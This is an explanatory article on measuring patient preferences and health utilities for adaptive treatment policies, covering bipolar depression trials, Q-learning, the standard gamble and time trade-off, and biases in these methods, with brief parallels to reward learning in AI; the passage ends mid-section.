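# Inferring patient preferences for adaptive treatment, and what it teaches about learning human values

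## Treatment policies, health utilities and learned rewards

Adaptive treatment is medical care that a clinician adjusts in stages, according to how the patient has responded. It suits chronic illnesses such as depression, epilepsy and back pain, where the first treatment often fails and the choice of the next depends on how the patient responded to it. Treatments for these illnesses usually do some harm as well as good, so the best choice also depends on what the patient cares about, such as how much drowsiness they would accept for a month without seizures.

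Health economists express such valuations as health utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values a state of health, usually on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Researchers find them by asking people what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, for better health. More recently, statisticians have started to use patients' valuations in rules that choose treatments stage by stage. Machine-learning researchers work on a closely related problem. They want a computer system to pursue what people want, but they cannot write that down in full, so they estimate it from people's ratings, comparisons and behaviour. In both fields the answers contain errors, and a person or a computer system then acts on them.

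### A treatment policy for bipolar depression

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and episodes of mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy whose milder form is called hypomania. Depressive episodes are more common, and suicide is more frequent during them, according to *The use of antidepressants for bipolar disorder* (Kessing, 2025). Doctors often add an antidepressant to the patient's mood stabiliser, a drug such as lithium that counters both depression and mania. The antidepressant may relieve the depression, but it may also trigger mania.

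A treatment policy is a set of rules, one per decision point, that picks the next treatment from the patient's history up to then. Wu, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, estimated one with two decision points. At the start, a patient whose depression came directly after a manic or hypomanic episode gets the mood stabiliser and a placebo. Other patients get an antidepressant on top of the mood stabiliser: bupropion if they are older, paroxetine if they are younger. Six weeks later a second rule covers the patients who started on placebo and have not improved. They get bupropion if they have sedation as a side effect and few signs of raised mood, and paroxetine otherwise. (Wu and colleagues point out that they do not know whether giving nothing at all would do as well as the placebo.)

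Let *H*ₖ stand for everything the clinician knows about the patient just before decision *k*. The rule πₖ takes *H*ₖ and returns a treatment, and the policy is the full list of rules (π₁, π₂, …), one for each decision. A policy doesn't have to be good, or even respond to what the clinician knows, so "give everyone paroxetine" is a policy too. Statisticians mostly call a policy a "dynamic treatment regime". *SMARTAR*, which describes a software package for designing trials, lists "treatment policy" and "adaptive intervention" as other names, and *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses "policy" and "dynamic treatment regime" interchangeably.

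### Why the outcomes conflict

Antidepressants are a hard case because the benefit is modest and the size of the harm is disputed. Kessing cites a 2024 pooled analysis of 18 randomised trials in which adding an antidepressant produced roughly one extra responder for every nine patients treated. An older pooled analysis in the same review put the rate of mania at 12.5% with antidepressants and 7.5% without, though it mixed bipolar patients with patients who had depression alone. Oliva, De Prisco and colleagues, in *Switch to mania after acute antidepressant treatment for bipolar depression*, pooled 13 trials covering 1,362 bipolar patients and found no antidepressant that raised the risk significantly above placebo. This is limited reassurance, because they rated their confidence in the evidence as low, and for one drug, venlafaxine, the data were consistent with anything from half the placebo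 risk to 43 times it.

Studies of health records cover many more patients than trials, but their results also conflict. *Risk of Switch to Mania/Hypomania in Bipolar Depressive Patients Treated with Antidepressants*, which used records from the United States, Germany, France and China, reports practically the same rate of mania with and without antidepressants. By contrast, according to *Neurobiology of Treatment-Emergent Mania Associated with Antidepressant*, a 2026 cohort study of 7,946 patients with bipolar I disorder (the form with full mania) found more hospital admissions for manic or mixed episodes among antidepressant users, with the highest risk among those who took an antidepressant alone. The four-country study found no significant difference between antidepressants alone and antidepressants combined with a mood stabiliser or antipsychotic, so a protective effect of mood stabilisers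 does not readily explain the conflict.

Other illnesses involve the same kind of trade-off, with less doubt about the facts. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) describes epilepsy patients who must choose between fewer seizures, which may let them keep driving, and clearer thinking. It also describes surgical patients who weigh strong pain relief from opioids against the risk of addiction. In type 2 diabetes, aggressive treatment tends to bring more benefit but also more acute adverse events.

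Most methods for estimating a treatment policy avoid the conflict by optimising one number. Wu and colleagues chose the depression score at week 12. They used raised mood as information about the patient, and it could stop someone from counting as a responder at six weeks, but a rise short of mania did not affect the final score. Their policy therefore aims to make depression as low as possible, which may or may not be the patient's goal.

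### The preference weight

The simplest repair is to score each treatment on both outcomes and average the scores, with weights that depend on the patient:

u = w × benefit + (1 − w) × tolerability

Here *u* is the composite outcome and *w* is the preference weight, the share of importance (from 0 to 1) that the patient gives to benefit. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, use this form with depression and mania in mind. Zhong and Wang use it for efficacy and toxicity and interpret the weights as a ratio, so that a patient with weight *w* cares w/(1 − w) times as much about efficacy as about toxicity. At w = 0.6 that ratio is 1.5. With more than two outcomes, each has its own weight and the weights add up to 1.

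The weight *w* depends on the scales used for benefit and tolerability. If a researcher changes the tolerability scale so that mild nausea lowers the score by twice as many points, the same patient needs a different *w*. The formula also assumes that enough benefit can always make up for poor tolerability, which some patients and doctors would reject. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative for such cases, which is to maximise benefit while capping the risk at each stage.

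An invented example shows what the weight does. Treatment A scores 0.8 on benefit and 0.4 on tolerability, while treatment B scores 0.6 and 0.7.

| | Benefit | Tolerability | u at w = 0.4 | u at w = 0.6 | u at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Treatment B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

A's lead over B is 0.2w − 0.3(1 − w), or 0.5w − 0.3. The patient therefore does better with A if w is above 0.6 and with B if it is below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, A and B are equally good.

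If a questionnaire measures *w* with some error, the error affects the choice of treatment only when it moves *w* across the threshold. Suppose one patient's true weight is 0.95 and the questionnaire gives 0.75. Both values lead to A, so the error does the patient no harm. If another patient's true weight is 0.62 and the questionnaire gives 0.58, the patient gets the wrong treatment, even though the error is only a fifth as large.

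When a measurement error leads to the wrong treatment, the loss depends on how far the true weight is from 0.6. The patient at 0.62 who gets B loses 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 of composite outcome, which hardly justifies a second questionnaire. A patient whose true weight is 0.9 but whose measured weight is 0.5 also gets B, and loses 0.15. The largest losses therefore come from large errors that put the measured weight on the wrong side of 0.6, and a measure of average accuracy in *w* does not identify them.

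The threshold depends on the treatments: it equals B's advantage in tolerability divided by the sum of the two advantages, here 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. If better trials showed that A's benefit score was 0.7, the threshold would rise to 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, and a patient with a weight of 0.7 should switch from A to B even though their preferences had not changed. If one treatment is better on both outcomes, there is no threshold and no reason to ask about *w*.

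Real patients seem to make trades of this kind. In *Preferences for Attributes of Oral Antipsychotic Treatments*, Doane, Boeri and colleagues (2024) ran a choice experiment with people who had schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder. Efficacy mattered most to them, and they would accept some weight gain or sedation to get more of it. These results describe groups, though, and the choice between A and B depends on whether a particular patient falls above or below 0.6.

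### Estimating a policy from a trial

An ordinary trial compares one treatment with another. It can show that two drugs each work without showing whether it is a good plan to start with the first and switch non-responders to the second. To compare policies like this, researchers use a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises patients again at later stages, often depending on how they responded.

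Wu and colleagues had data from such a trial, part of a large American study of bipolar disorder called STEP-BD. The trial randomised 365 patients on mood stabilisers to bupropion, paroxetine or placebo. After six weeks, it randomly assigned one of the two antidepressants to each placebo patient who had not responded, and raised the dose for non-responders already on an antidepressant. Without this second randomisation, doctors might have given the more sedating drug to the more agitated patients, and the agitation could have caused a later difference between the groups.

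Q-learning is a method for turning such data into a policy. It estimates the expected future value of each treatment given the patient's history, and it works backwards from the last stage:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the final outcome from the history at stage 2 and the stage 2 treatment. Call the prediction Q₂(h₂, a₂). The stage 2 rule is to pick the treatment with the best Q₂.
2. For each patient who faced a stage 2 choice, replace the outcome they actually had with the best predicted Q₂, which is what they could have expected under the stage 2 rule.
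3. Fit a second regression that predicts this new quantity from the history at stage 1 and the stage 1 treatment. Call it Q₁(h₁, a₁). The stage 1 rule is to pick the treatment with the best Q₁.

Q-learning works backwards because a good first treatment can leave a patient with poor options later. Take two invented drugs, P and R, and a final outcome between 0 and 1. With P, 60% of patients respond and end at 0.8, but the best second treatment gets the rest only to 0.3. With R, 50% respond and end at 0.8, and the best second treatment gets the rest to 0.6. P has the better response rate at six weeks, so someone who looks only at that would pick it. Over both stages, P averages 0.60 and R averages 0.70, so Q-learning picks R.

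Wu and colleagues applied the method to the bipolar trial and obtained the policy described earlier. They estimated that patients treated under it would have an average depression score of 2.13 at week 12, on a scale that runs to 22, compared with 3.71 under the best fixed sequence, placebo followed by high-dose bupropion. This gap is probably too large, because they evaluated the policy on the same trial they had used to build it. The trial also had no further information on 104 patients after six weeks, and only 78 non-responders remained for the second stage. They present the result as a hypothesis for later trials to test.

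Q-learning works with any outcome that is a single number, so a researcher can replace the depression score with the composite *u*. The policy then depends on *w*. A researcher might want this in a trial like BEST, a back-pain SMART with two 12-week periods that Mauck, Lotz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Back Pain Consortium (BACPAC) Research Program*. Its main outcome is a short scale of pain, enjoyment of life and general activity. Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that a patient who values physical function over pain relief should in principle get a different sequence of treatments from a patient with the opposite priorities, and no fixed scale can suit both patients.

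### Learned rewards

Q-learning came to medicine from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions maximise a numerical objective called the reward function. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, giving one point for a win, but nobody knows how to write one for "be helpful" or "drive considerately".

Reward learning estimates the reward function from people's choices, ratings or behaviour. The wider aim of getting AI systems to act on human values is called value learning. In one common version of reward learning, people see two examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer, and researchers fit a reward function that agrees with those comparisons as well as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from decisions that someone has already made, assuming that the decision-maker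 was roughly pursuing it. Luckett and colleagues applied this idea to medicine. They assumed that clinicians try, imperfectly, to do what is best by each patient's own weights, and inferred those weights from the treatments the clinicians chose.

The vocabulary of the two fields lines up fairly well:

| Medicine | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Health utility or composite outcome | Reward function |
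| Treatment policy | Policy of an AI system: its rule for choosing an action in each situation |
| Patient's answer to a question about preferences | Human feedback |
| Clinician's choice of treatment | Demonstration by an expert |

Zitovsky and colleagues point out that learning from comparisons has worked in games and robotics, where a computer can generate as many runs as needed. A patient goes through only one course of treatment and has no other to compare it with. They add that the usual method yields one reward function for a whole population, whereas a clinician needs to know how the individual patient weighs the outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to SMARTs for a different reason. These trials assign treatments at random, so the assignments carry no information about what anyone wanted.

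In both fields, a choice can also be consistent with different preferences. In the A/B example, if a patient who accepts the scores in the table chooses A, an observer learns only that the patient's weight is at least 0.6. Weights of 0.65 and 0.95 explain that choice equally well, but they can lead to different choices if the next pair of treatments has a threshold of 0.8.

### Effects, values and authority

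Treatment decisions involve three separate questions: what the treatment causes, how much the patient values the results, and who has the authority to decide. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for an answer to another.

Whether antidepressants trigger mania is a question about causes, which can be settled with trials and good records but not by asking patients how much they fear mania. Whether a given risk of mania is worth a given chance of relief is a question about values, and trials can help with it only by measuring the risk. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour can confuse the two. Suppose a patient turns down A and takes B. An observer who assumes that the patient accepts the scores in the table concludes that *w* is at most 0.6. But the patient may have heard that A does not work very well, and would put its benefit at 0.7. The threshold is then 0.75, so the patient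 could have a weight of 0.7 and still choose B. The observer has then mistaken a belief about the drug for a value, and would wrongly go on recommending B after the patient had learned the facts.

Even perfect estimates of effects and values would support only a recommendation, and the authority to decide is a separate matter. STEP-BD's procedures kept recommendation and authority apart. Patients entered a standard pathway in which they and their doctors made decisions together. Randomisation required further consent, and those who declined it stayed in standard care. Those who accepted could leave at any time if they or their doctors preferred, without having to show that leaving would improve their expected outcome. Likewise, if a patient with a weight of 0.8 understands every number in the table and still refuses treatment A, the doctor may not give it.

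## How the standard gamble and the time trade-off measure a utility

A health utility, unlike a preference weight, places a whole state of health on a scale that includes death. The two main ways to measure it are the standard gamble, which uses a question about risk of death, and the time trade-off, which uses a question about years of life.

### The standard gamble

An interviewer who follows the *Standard Gamble Interview Script* first asks the respondent to rank several health states from best to worst. The interviewer then picks one state and asks the respondent to choose between staying in it for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either perfect health or death. A "chance board" shows the odds as a circle, yellow for health and blue for death. The interviewer also gives the odds as counts, for example that 90 of every 100 people who take the gamble recover and 10 die. Respondents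 practise on an imaginary leg injury, choosing between a permanent limp and an operation that might kill them.

The real questions begin with two checks. If B offers a 100% chance of perfect health, everyone should take it, so the interviewer asks anyone who doesn't for a reason. If B offers certain death, a respondent who still takes it must think the state is worse than death. After that the interviewer closes in from both ends, in steps of 5 percentage points and then of 1. An invented respondent might answer like this:

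| Chance of perfect health in B | Chance of death in B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | B |
| 0% | 100% | A |
| 95% | 5% | B |
| 5% | 95% | A |
| 90% | 10% | B |
| 10% | 90% | A |
| 85% | 15% | B |
| 15% | 85% | A |
| 80% | 20% | A |
| 81% | 19% | A |
| 82% | 18% | A |
| 83% | 17% | Cannot choose |

The respondent is indifferent at 83%, so the utility of the state is 0.83. The reason comes from expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, writes U(Q,T) for the utility of living T years in health state Q, and assumes that it splits into two factors:

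U(Q,T) = H(Q) × G(T)

H is the value of the state and G is the value of the length of time. Full health has H = 1, and death has U = 0. If the person is indifferent when the chance of full health is *p*, then

H(Q) × G(T) = p × 1 × G(T) + (1 − p) × 0

and dividing both sides by G(T) leaves H(Q) = p.

G(T) cancels because both options last T years, so the answer doesn't depend on how the person values a long life against a short one. The method assumes that people treat probabilities as the theory requires, but many distort them and feel losses more keenly than gains.

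John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed expected utility theory as part of their theory of games, but they never proposed the standard gamble, as Lugnér and Krabbe (2020) point out in *An overview of the time trade-off method*. The origin of the standard gamble is hard to trace. In one of its first uses in health, two physicians imagined drawing pills from a box to cure a patient, at the risk of drawing one that would kill the patient.

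### The time trade-off

George Torrance developed the time trade-off in a 1971 dissertation and a 1972 paper with colleagues, because people found the probabilities in the gamble hard to handle. Fanshel and Bush had discussed the basic idea in 1970. According to Lugnér and Krabbe, Torrance meant it as a short cut. Researchers would measure some health states with both methods, work out how the answers were related, and use the easier question for the rest. The time trade-off was never meant to replace the gamble, but it has largely done so for the most widely used health questionnaire.

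The respondent chooses between ten years in the health state and *x* years in full health, each followed by death. *Time to tweak the TTO* describes a procedure in which the interviewer first sets *x* to 10, where the respondent should clearly prefer full health, and then to 0, which amounts to immediate death. The third offer is 5 years, and later offers go up or down by a year or half a year. For example, a respondent might prefer the ten years in the health state at *x* = 5 and *x* = 6, prefer full health at *x* = 7, and be unable to choose at *x* = 6.5.

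Call the longer period T₁ and the shorter one T₂. Indifference means that

H(Q) × G(T₁) = 1 × G(T₂)

so H(Q) = G(T₂) / G(T₁). G no longer cancels, because the two lives differ in length. The usual formula, H = T₂/T₁, follows only if G is linear, so that ten years are worth exactly twice as much as five. In that case the respondent's utility is 6.5/10 = 0.65.

Now suppose each extra year matters less to the respondent than the year before, and G(T) is the square root of T. The true utility of the state is then √6.5 / √10, or about 0.81. The formula counted the 3.5 late years the respondent gave up at full value, although they were worth relatively little to the respondent. A standard gamble would have given 0.81 if the respondent obeyed expected utility theory. Bleichrodt proves that the trade-off gives too low a utility whenever G is concave (each year adds less than the last) and too high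 a utility whenever G is convex. The studies he cites mostly point to a concave G.

The order of the offers also affects the answer. The review *Time trade-off* reports utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher when the interviewer shortens the healthy life one step at a time than when the offers jump back and forth between long and short. This difference is nearly as large as the error in the square-root example, and it could change the recommendation for a patient close to the threshold between two treatments.

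### States worse than death

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, that state has a utility below 0, which neither of the questions above can measure. Under the gamble script, the interviewer confirms this preference and records it, but asks no further questions to measure how far below 0 the utility is.

The first large population study to use the trade-off, the British Measurement and Valuation of Health study, asked a different question in these cases. The respondent imagined *t* years in the bad state followed by 10 − *t* years in full health, and the interviewer varied *t* until this was as good as dying immediately. If time has linear value and the two periods add up, then

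H × t + (10 − t) = 0, which gives H = 1 − 10/t

At t = 5 the utility is −1, and at t = 2.5 it is −3. The interviewers measured t in quarter-years, so the lowest possible utility was −39. In an average, one such value cancels 39 values of +1. Researchers therefore compressed the negative values into a narrower range, using rules that were more or less arbitrary.

Most newer studies use a composite time trade-off, explained in *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol*. Respondents answer the ordinary time trade-off question for states better than death. For states worse than death, they compare *x* years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. When a respondent is indifferent between the two, x = 10 + 10H, where H is the bad state's utility, so H = (x − 10)/10, which ranges from −1 to 0.

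This removes extreme values such as −39, but it also means that no utility can fall below −1. A respondent who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones gets −1, and so does one who would have given up thirty. Lugnér and Krabbe report that valuation studies using this method hardly distinguished among states worse than death. A negative utility is therefore decent evidence that someone would rather be dead than in that state, but weak evidence of how strong that preference is.

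### Speech and survival

Cancer of the larynx is the best-known early case of such trade-offs changing the preferred treatment. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) looked at stage T3 tumours, which have immobilised the vocal cords but not spread beyond them. At the time, about 60% of patients who had their larynx removed survived three years, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40% of patients survived that long.

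McNeil and colleagues interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers) about how they valued length of life and keeping their voice. They then used expected utility theory to work out which treatment suited each person's answers. Radiation suited about 20% of them, whereas a doctor who looks only at survival would recommend surgery to everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much a patient must value normal speech for radiation to be the better choice. It counts only the chance of being alive at three years, and *v* is the value of life without normal speech relative to life with it. Surgery is worth 0.60 × *v*, and radiation is worth 0.30 to 0.40. Radiation is therefore better only if *v* is below 0.5 at the lower survival figure, or below about 0.67 at the higher one. For a patient whose *v* is between those values, the better choice depends on which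 survival figure is right.

Twenty per cent of the 37 volunteers is about seven people. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from one in ten to one in three. They also did not have cancer, which Wise, Fried and colleagues called a serious flaw in *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the journal. The study is good evidence that people differ enough for the "best" treatment to differ too, but it does not reliably show how many patients would choose radiation.

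The treatment options have also changed. According to OncoLink's *Induction chemotherapy plus radiation compared with surgery plus radiation*, a 1991 trial in American veterans tested whether chemotherapy followed by radiation could preserve the larynx without reducing survival. If it can, *v* hardly matters. But the newer treatments have their own trade-off. Forastiere and colleagues (2003) compared three ways of treating laryngeal cancer without removing the larynx and found similar overall survival in all three, but severe toxic effects in 81 to 82% of patients who had chemotherapy and 61% of those who had radiation alone.

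### Ratings, choices and ready-made values

Several other methods produce numbers that look like utilities, and the simplest is a rating scale, on which people mark how good a health state is, usually from 0 to 100. It is quick, but respondents don't have to give anything up for better health. Someone can rate a bad knee at 60 and still refuse an operation with a 1% risk of death, so the rating should not be treated as a utility of 0.6.

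In a discrete choice experiment, people see two or more options described by the same attributes, say pain, mobility and length of life, and pick the one they prefer. Researchers then fit a model in which each option has a score V, usually a weighted sum of its attributes. A common version is

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The ratio of two weights is the rate at which respondents would trade one attribute for the other. If a 10-point higher chance of relief adds 0.4 to V and gaining 5 kg subtracts 0.6, the typical respondent would accept the 5 kg in exchange for a 15-point higher chance of relief. Doane and colleagues' study of antipsychotics was an experiment of this kind, and people's comparisons of two examples of an AI system's behaviour have much the same form.

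The formula uses only the difference V_A − V_B, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because the fitted differences shrink when respondents answer more carelessly, even if their values stay the same. For this reason, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, a study of the English public, describes the results of choice experiments as relative values without anchors, unlike trade-off values, which are anchored at 0 and 1. Researchers can supply the anchors by including death or length of life among the choices, or by combining the experiment with a time trade-off. The English study combined the two methods, and each participant completed ten trade-off tasks and seven choices.

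Seven choices are far too few to estimate one person's weights, so studies usually report an average over the sample. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used a newer online method to build a separate set of values for each of 874 people, and checked those values against three held-back choices.

The probability trade-off is closer to an actual consultation. The interviewer describes two real treatments with their chances of benefit and harm, asks which one the patient prefers, and then changes one of the chances until the patient switches. Suppose a patient prefers the milder of two drugs when the stronger one raises the chance of remission by 5 points, and switches when the gain reaches 12. If the gain in trials is 20 points, the patient should take the stronger drug. This method doesn't require the interviewer to compute a utility, or to mention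 death unless it is one of the risks. But the 12-point threshold applies only to this pair of drugs, so the interviewer has to start again for a third drug with a different side effect.

Most economic evaluations use a short questionnaire instead of these interviews. Patients report their health state, and researchers look up its utility. The most common questionnaire is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A "value set" assigns a utility to each state, based on interviews with the general public rather than with the patients themselves.

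*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) provides Britain's new value set. It used 1,200 composite trade-off interviews covering 102 states, and a statistical model to estimate values for the other 3,023. The study's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, reports a value of −0.567 for the worst state, compared with −0.594 in the old set for the three-level version. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the National Health Service should pay for, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body. The change applies only to evaluations that start after NICE has updated its manuals.

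The old values came from interviews in the early 1990s. In an earlier replacement for England, the worst state had a value of −0.285 and 5.1% of states fell below 0, compared with over a third in the old set. NICE declined to recommend it because independent reviewers had raised concerns about the data and the modelling.

Such differences affect which drugs look worth buying. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) gives results for 39 past decisions recalculated with the new values but the same drug effects on patients. The cost of gaining one year of full health, or its equivalent, fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. For medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, the cost rose by a median of 59%.

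### Adding up a course of treatment

Patients in adaptive treatment pass through several states of health, so the utilities of those states have to be combined. The standard method is to multiply the time spent in each state by that state's utility and add up the results, which gives a total in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

Suppose one treatment gives two years at a utility of 0.6 and then eight years at 0.9, while another gives ten years at 0.8.

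- First treatment: 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.9 = 1.2 + 7.2 = 8.4 QALYs
- Second treatment: 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 QALYs

The first treatment scores 0.4 higher than the second. Its bad years come first, so patients who care more about the near future might object to it, but they would have to discount the future by roughly 15% a year for the two treatments to score the same.

The sum rests on the strong assumption that a year at 0.9 is worth 0.9 regardless of what comes before or after it. With five possible states and four periods, an interviewer then needs only five utilities. Without the assumption, each of the 5⁴ = 625 possible paths through those states could need its own value. The assumption also lets Q-learning add the value of the current period to the best expected value of the later ones.

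### When the periods do not add up

If ten years in a health state are worth ten times as much as one year, a person who would give up 2 years out of 10 to be healthy should also give up 8 out of 40. Health economists call this constant proportional trade-off. Lugnér and Krabbe describe the evidence for it as mixed. Doubts about it date from the first use of the time trade-off, for kidney dialysis, when Torrance and colleagues concluded that the value of a state depends on how long a person spends in it.

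Ordinary impatience is enough to break the rule. Suppose a person values a state at H = 0.8 and discounts the future at 5% a year. They would accept about 7.6 healthy years in place of 10 years in the state, which gives a measured utility of 0.76. In place of 40 years, they would accept about 23.5, which gives 0.59, even though their opinion of the state hasn't changed. A researcher who applies a value measured over ten years to a young patient's whole life will get that patient's trade-offs wrong.

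Passing the test doesn't prove the formula is right, either. The respondent with the square-root G would accept 65% of any period and so satisfies constant proportional trade-off, but the formula gives 0.65 for a state whose utility is 0.81.

Maximal endurable time is a more serious problem: some states seem bearable for a while and unbearable after that. Suppose a patient prefers five years on a ventilator to immediate death, but also prefers five years on it to ten. G must rise with time because more years of full health are always better, and H must be above 0 because five years on the ventilator are better than death. H × G(T) is then larger for ten years than for five, which contradicts the patient's preference. No choice of H and G can represent this patient, so the starting assumption for both interviews fails, and the standard gamble will give a different *p* for each length of time.

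Other patients dislike decline. If the first treatment in the example were reversed, with the eight years at 0.9 first and the two at 0.6 last, the total would still be 8.4 QALYs. An impatient person would prefer this order, since the good years come sooner. Someone who dreads getting worse would prefer the original order. If the drop itself is worse for them than losing 0.4 of a healthy year, they would also prefer the steady ten years at 0.8 to the reversed order. These opposite preferences could cancel out in a group's average answer, so that order seems not to matter even when it matters to nearly everyone in the group.

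One remedy is to ask about whole paths. The interviewer describes the two hard years and the eight good ones together, and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. For a choice between two certain paths, this method needs neither additivity nor a linear G, because the better path is the one worth more healthy years. But treatments rarely guarantee a path. A policy might lead to one path with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and averaging their healthy-year equivalents again assumes that the value of time is linear. Using the standard gamble for whole paths avoids that assumption, but the respondent then has to imagine ten years of changing health and a risk of death at the same time.

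## Why the methods disagree and how to model the errors in people's answers

The standard gamble usually gives a higher utility than the time trade-off for the same state of health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, asked 97 students to value three health states with both methods. For the mildest, which meant slight problems with walking and usual activities, the average utility was 0.75 with the gamble and 0.67 with the trade-off. For the worst, the averages were 0.52 and 0.39. Different versions of the gamble also give different utilities. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an experiment in which the utility of a single state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure.

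If a person's two answers reflect the same values, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. To work out which, and by how much, a researcher needs a response model, an assumption about how a person's preference produces their answer. The standard formulas already include such assumptions. The formula for the standard gamble assumes expected utility theory, and the one for the time trade-off assumes that value increases linearly with time.

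### Four sources of error

Economists traditionally attributed the gap to the declining value of later years, which lowers trade-off utilities but not gamble utilities. A convenient formula for this is G(T) = Tʳ, where *r* below 1 means that later years add less. With *r* = 0.8, a trade-off answer of 0.70 corresponds to a utility of 0.70^0.8, or about 0.75.

Bleichrodt noticed that if the curvature of G were the only problem, the gamble should reflect people's preferences at least as faithfully as the trade-off does, because the gamble makes no assumption about the value of time. But several studies had found the trade-off more faithful. Something had to be wrong with the gamble as well, and Bleichrodt proposed three further causes from the psychology of choice.

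One is probability weighting, people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, with the crossover at about 0.35. In Bleichrodt's example, a respondent answers 0.70 but treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%, so the gamble, and therefore the health state, has a utility of only 0.55 for that person. Most gamble answers are well above 0.35, so the error usually makes the measured utility too high. For a state so bad that the answer is 0.20, it would make the measured utility too low. The trade-off avoids this problem because it involves no probabilities.

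Loss aversion affects both methods. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses weigh more. In the gamble, the natural reference point is the health state being valued, because the respondent can have it for certain. Full health is then a gain and death a loss, so the respondent wants better odds than expected utility theory would require. In the trade-off, the respondent gains health but loses years, and so gives up fewer of them. Both methods therefore produce utilities that are too high. The direction of the error depends on the wording, though. If the interviewer instead asks how many years in the poor state would be as good as seven healthy ones, the respondent loses health and gains years, wants more years as compensation, and ends up with a utility that is too low.

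The last cause, scale compatibility, is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in. A trade-off answer is a number of years, so respondents pay more attention to years and give up fewer, which raises the utility. A gamble answer is a probability, but the question contains three of them, so the direction of the effect is unpredictable. Respondents who focus on the certainty of the health state or the chance of death will ask for better odds, while those who focus on the chance of a cure will accept worse ones.

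| Cause | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Later years count for less | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Too high |

Loss aversion contributes less to the gap than the table suggests. Let λ be the number of times more heavily losses count than gains. If loss aversion is the only distortion, an answer *a* has the same meaning in either method:

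H = a / (a + λ(1 − a))

With λ = 2, an answer of 0.70 corresponds to a utility of 0.54, whether it came from a gamble or a trade-off. Loss aversion can therefore make both methods badly wrong without making them disagree, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

### Do the trade-off's errors cancel?

In Bleichrodt's analysis, one error makes the trade-off utility too low and two make it too high, so the errors may roughly cancel. An earlier experiment by Bleichrodt and Johannesson supports this. Trade-off utilities agreed best with people's own preferences when the researchers assumed a discount rate of about zero, which leaves the curvature uncorrected. If the errors cancel, correcting only for curvature will make the utilities less accurate. Bleichrodt called the conclusion tentative.

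Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) reached a different conclusion in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*. They asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis, and used a separate set of gambles to measure how each person valued length of life. The median *r* was 0.80, the value in the example above, but about a quarter of respondents showed the opposite pattern, and correcting everyone's trade-off answers hardly changed the averages. They argued that such a small error could not offset two errors in the opposite direction. They also pointed out that the trade-off utilities were higher than the gamble utilities after the correction they thought best justified. This is weaker evidence, because it assumes that the correction is right. They acknowledged that two studies with similarly long durations had found no loss aversion, which would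 remove one of the two upward errors.

A rough calculation supports van Osch and colleagues. If someone with r = 0.8 gives a trade-off answer of 0.70, the two errors cancel when λ is about 1.3. Lipman and colleagues found a median λ of 2 among their students, which would make the true utility about 0.60.

Their data also cast doubt on whether the one error thought to make trade-off utilities too low does so. They measured how people value losing years separately from gaining them, and found that the first years lost mattered most to people. Correcting for this alone *lowered* the mildest state's average trade-off utility from 0.67 to 0.61, and correcting for loss aversion alone lowered it to 0.54. On this evidence, trade-off utilities are probably too high on average, though less so than gamble utilities.

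### A correction for gamble answers

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed keeping the questions but changing the formula used to interpret the answers. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose, which combines loss aversion and probability weighting.

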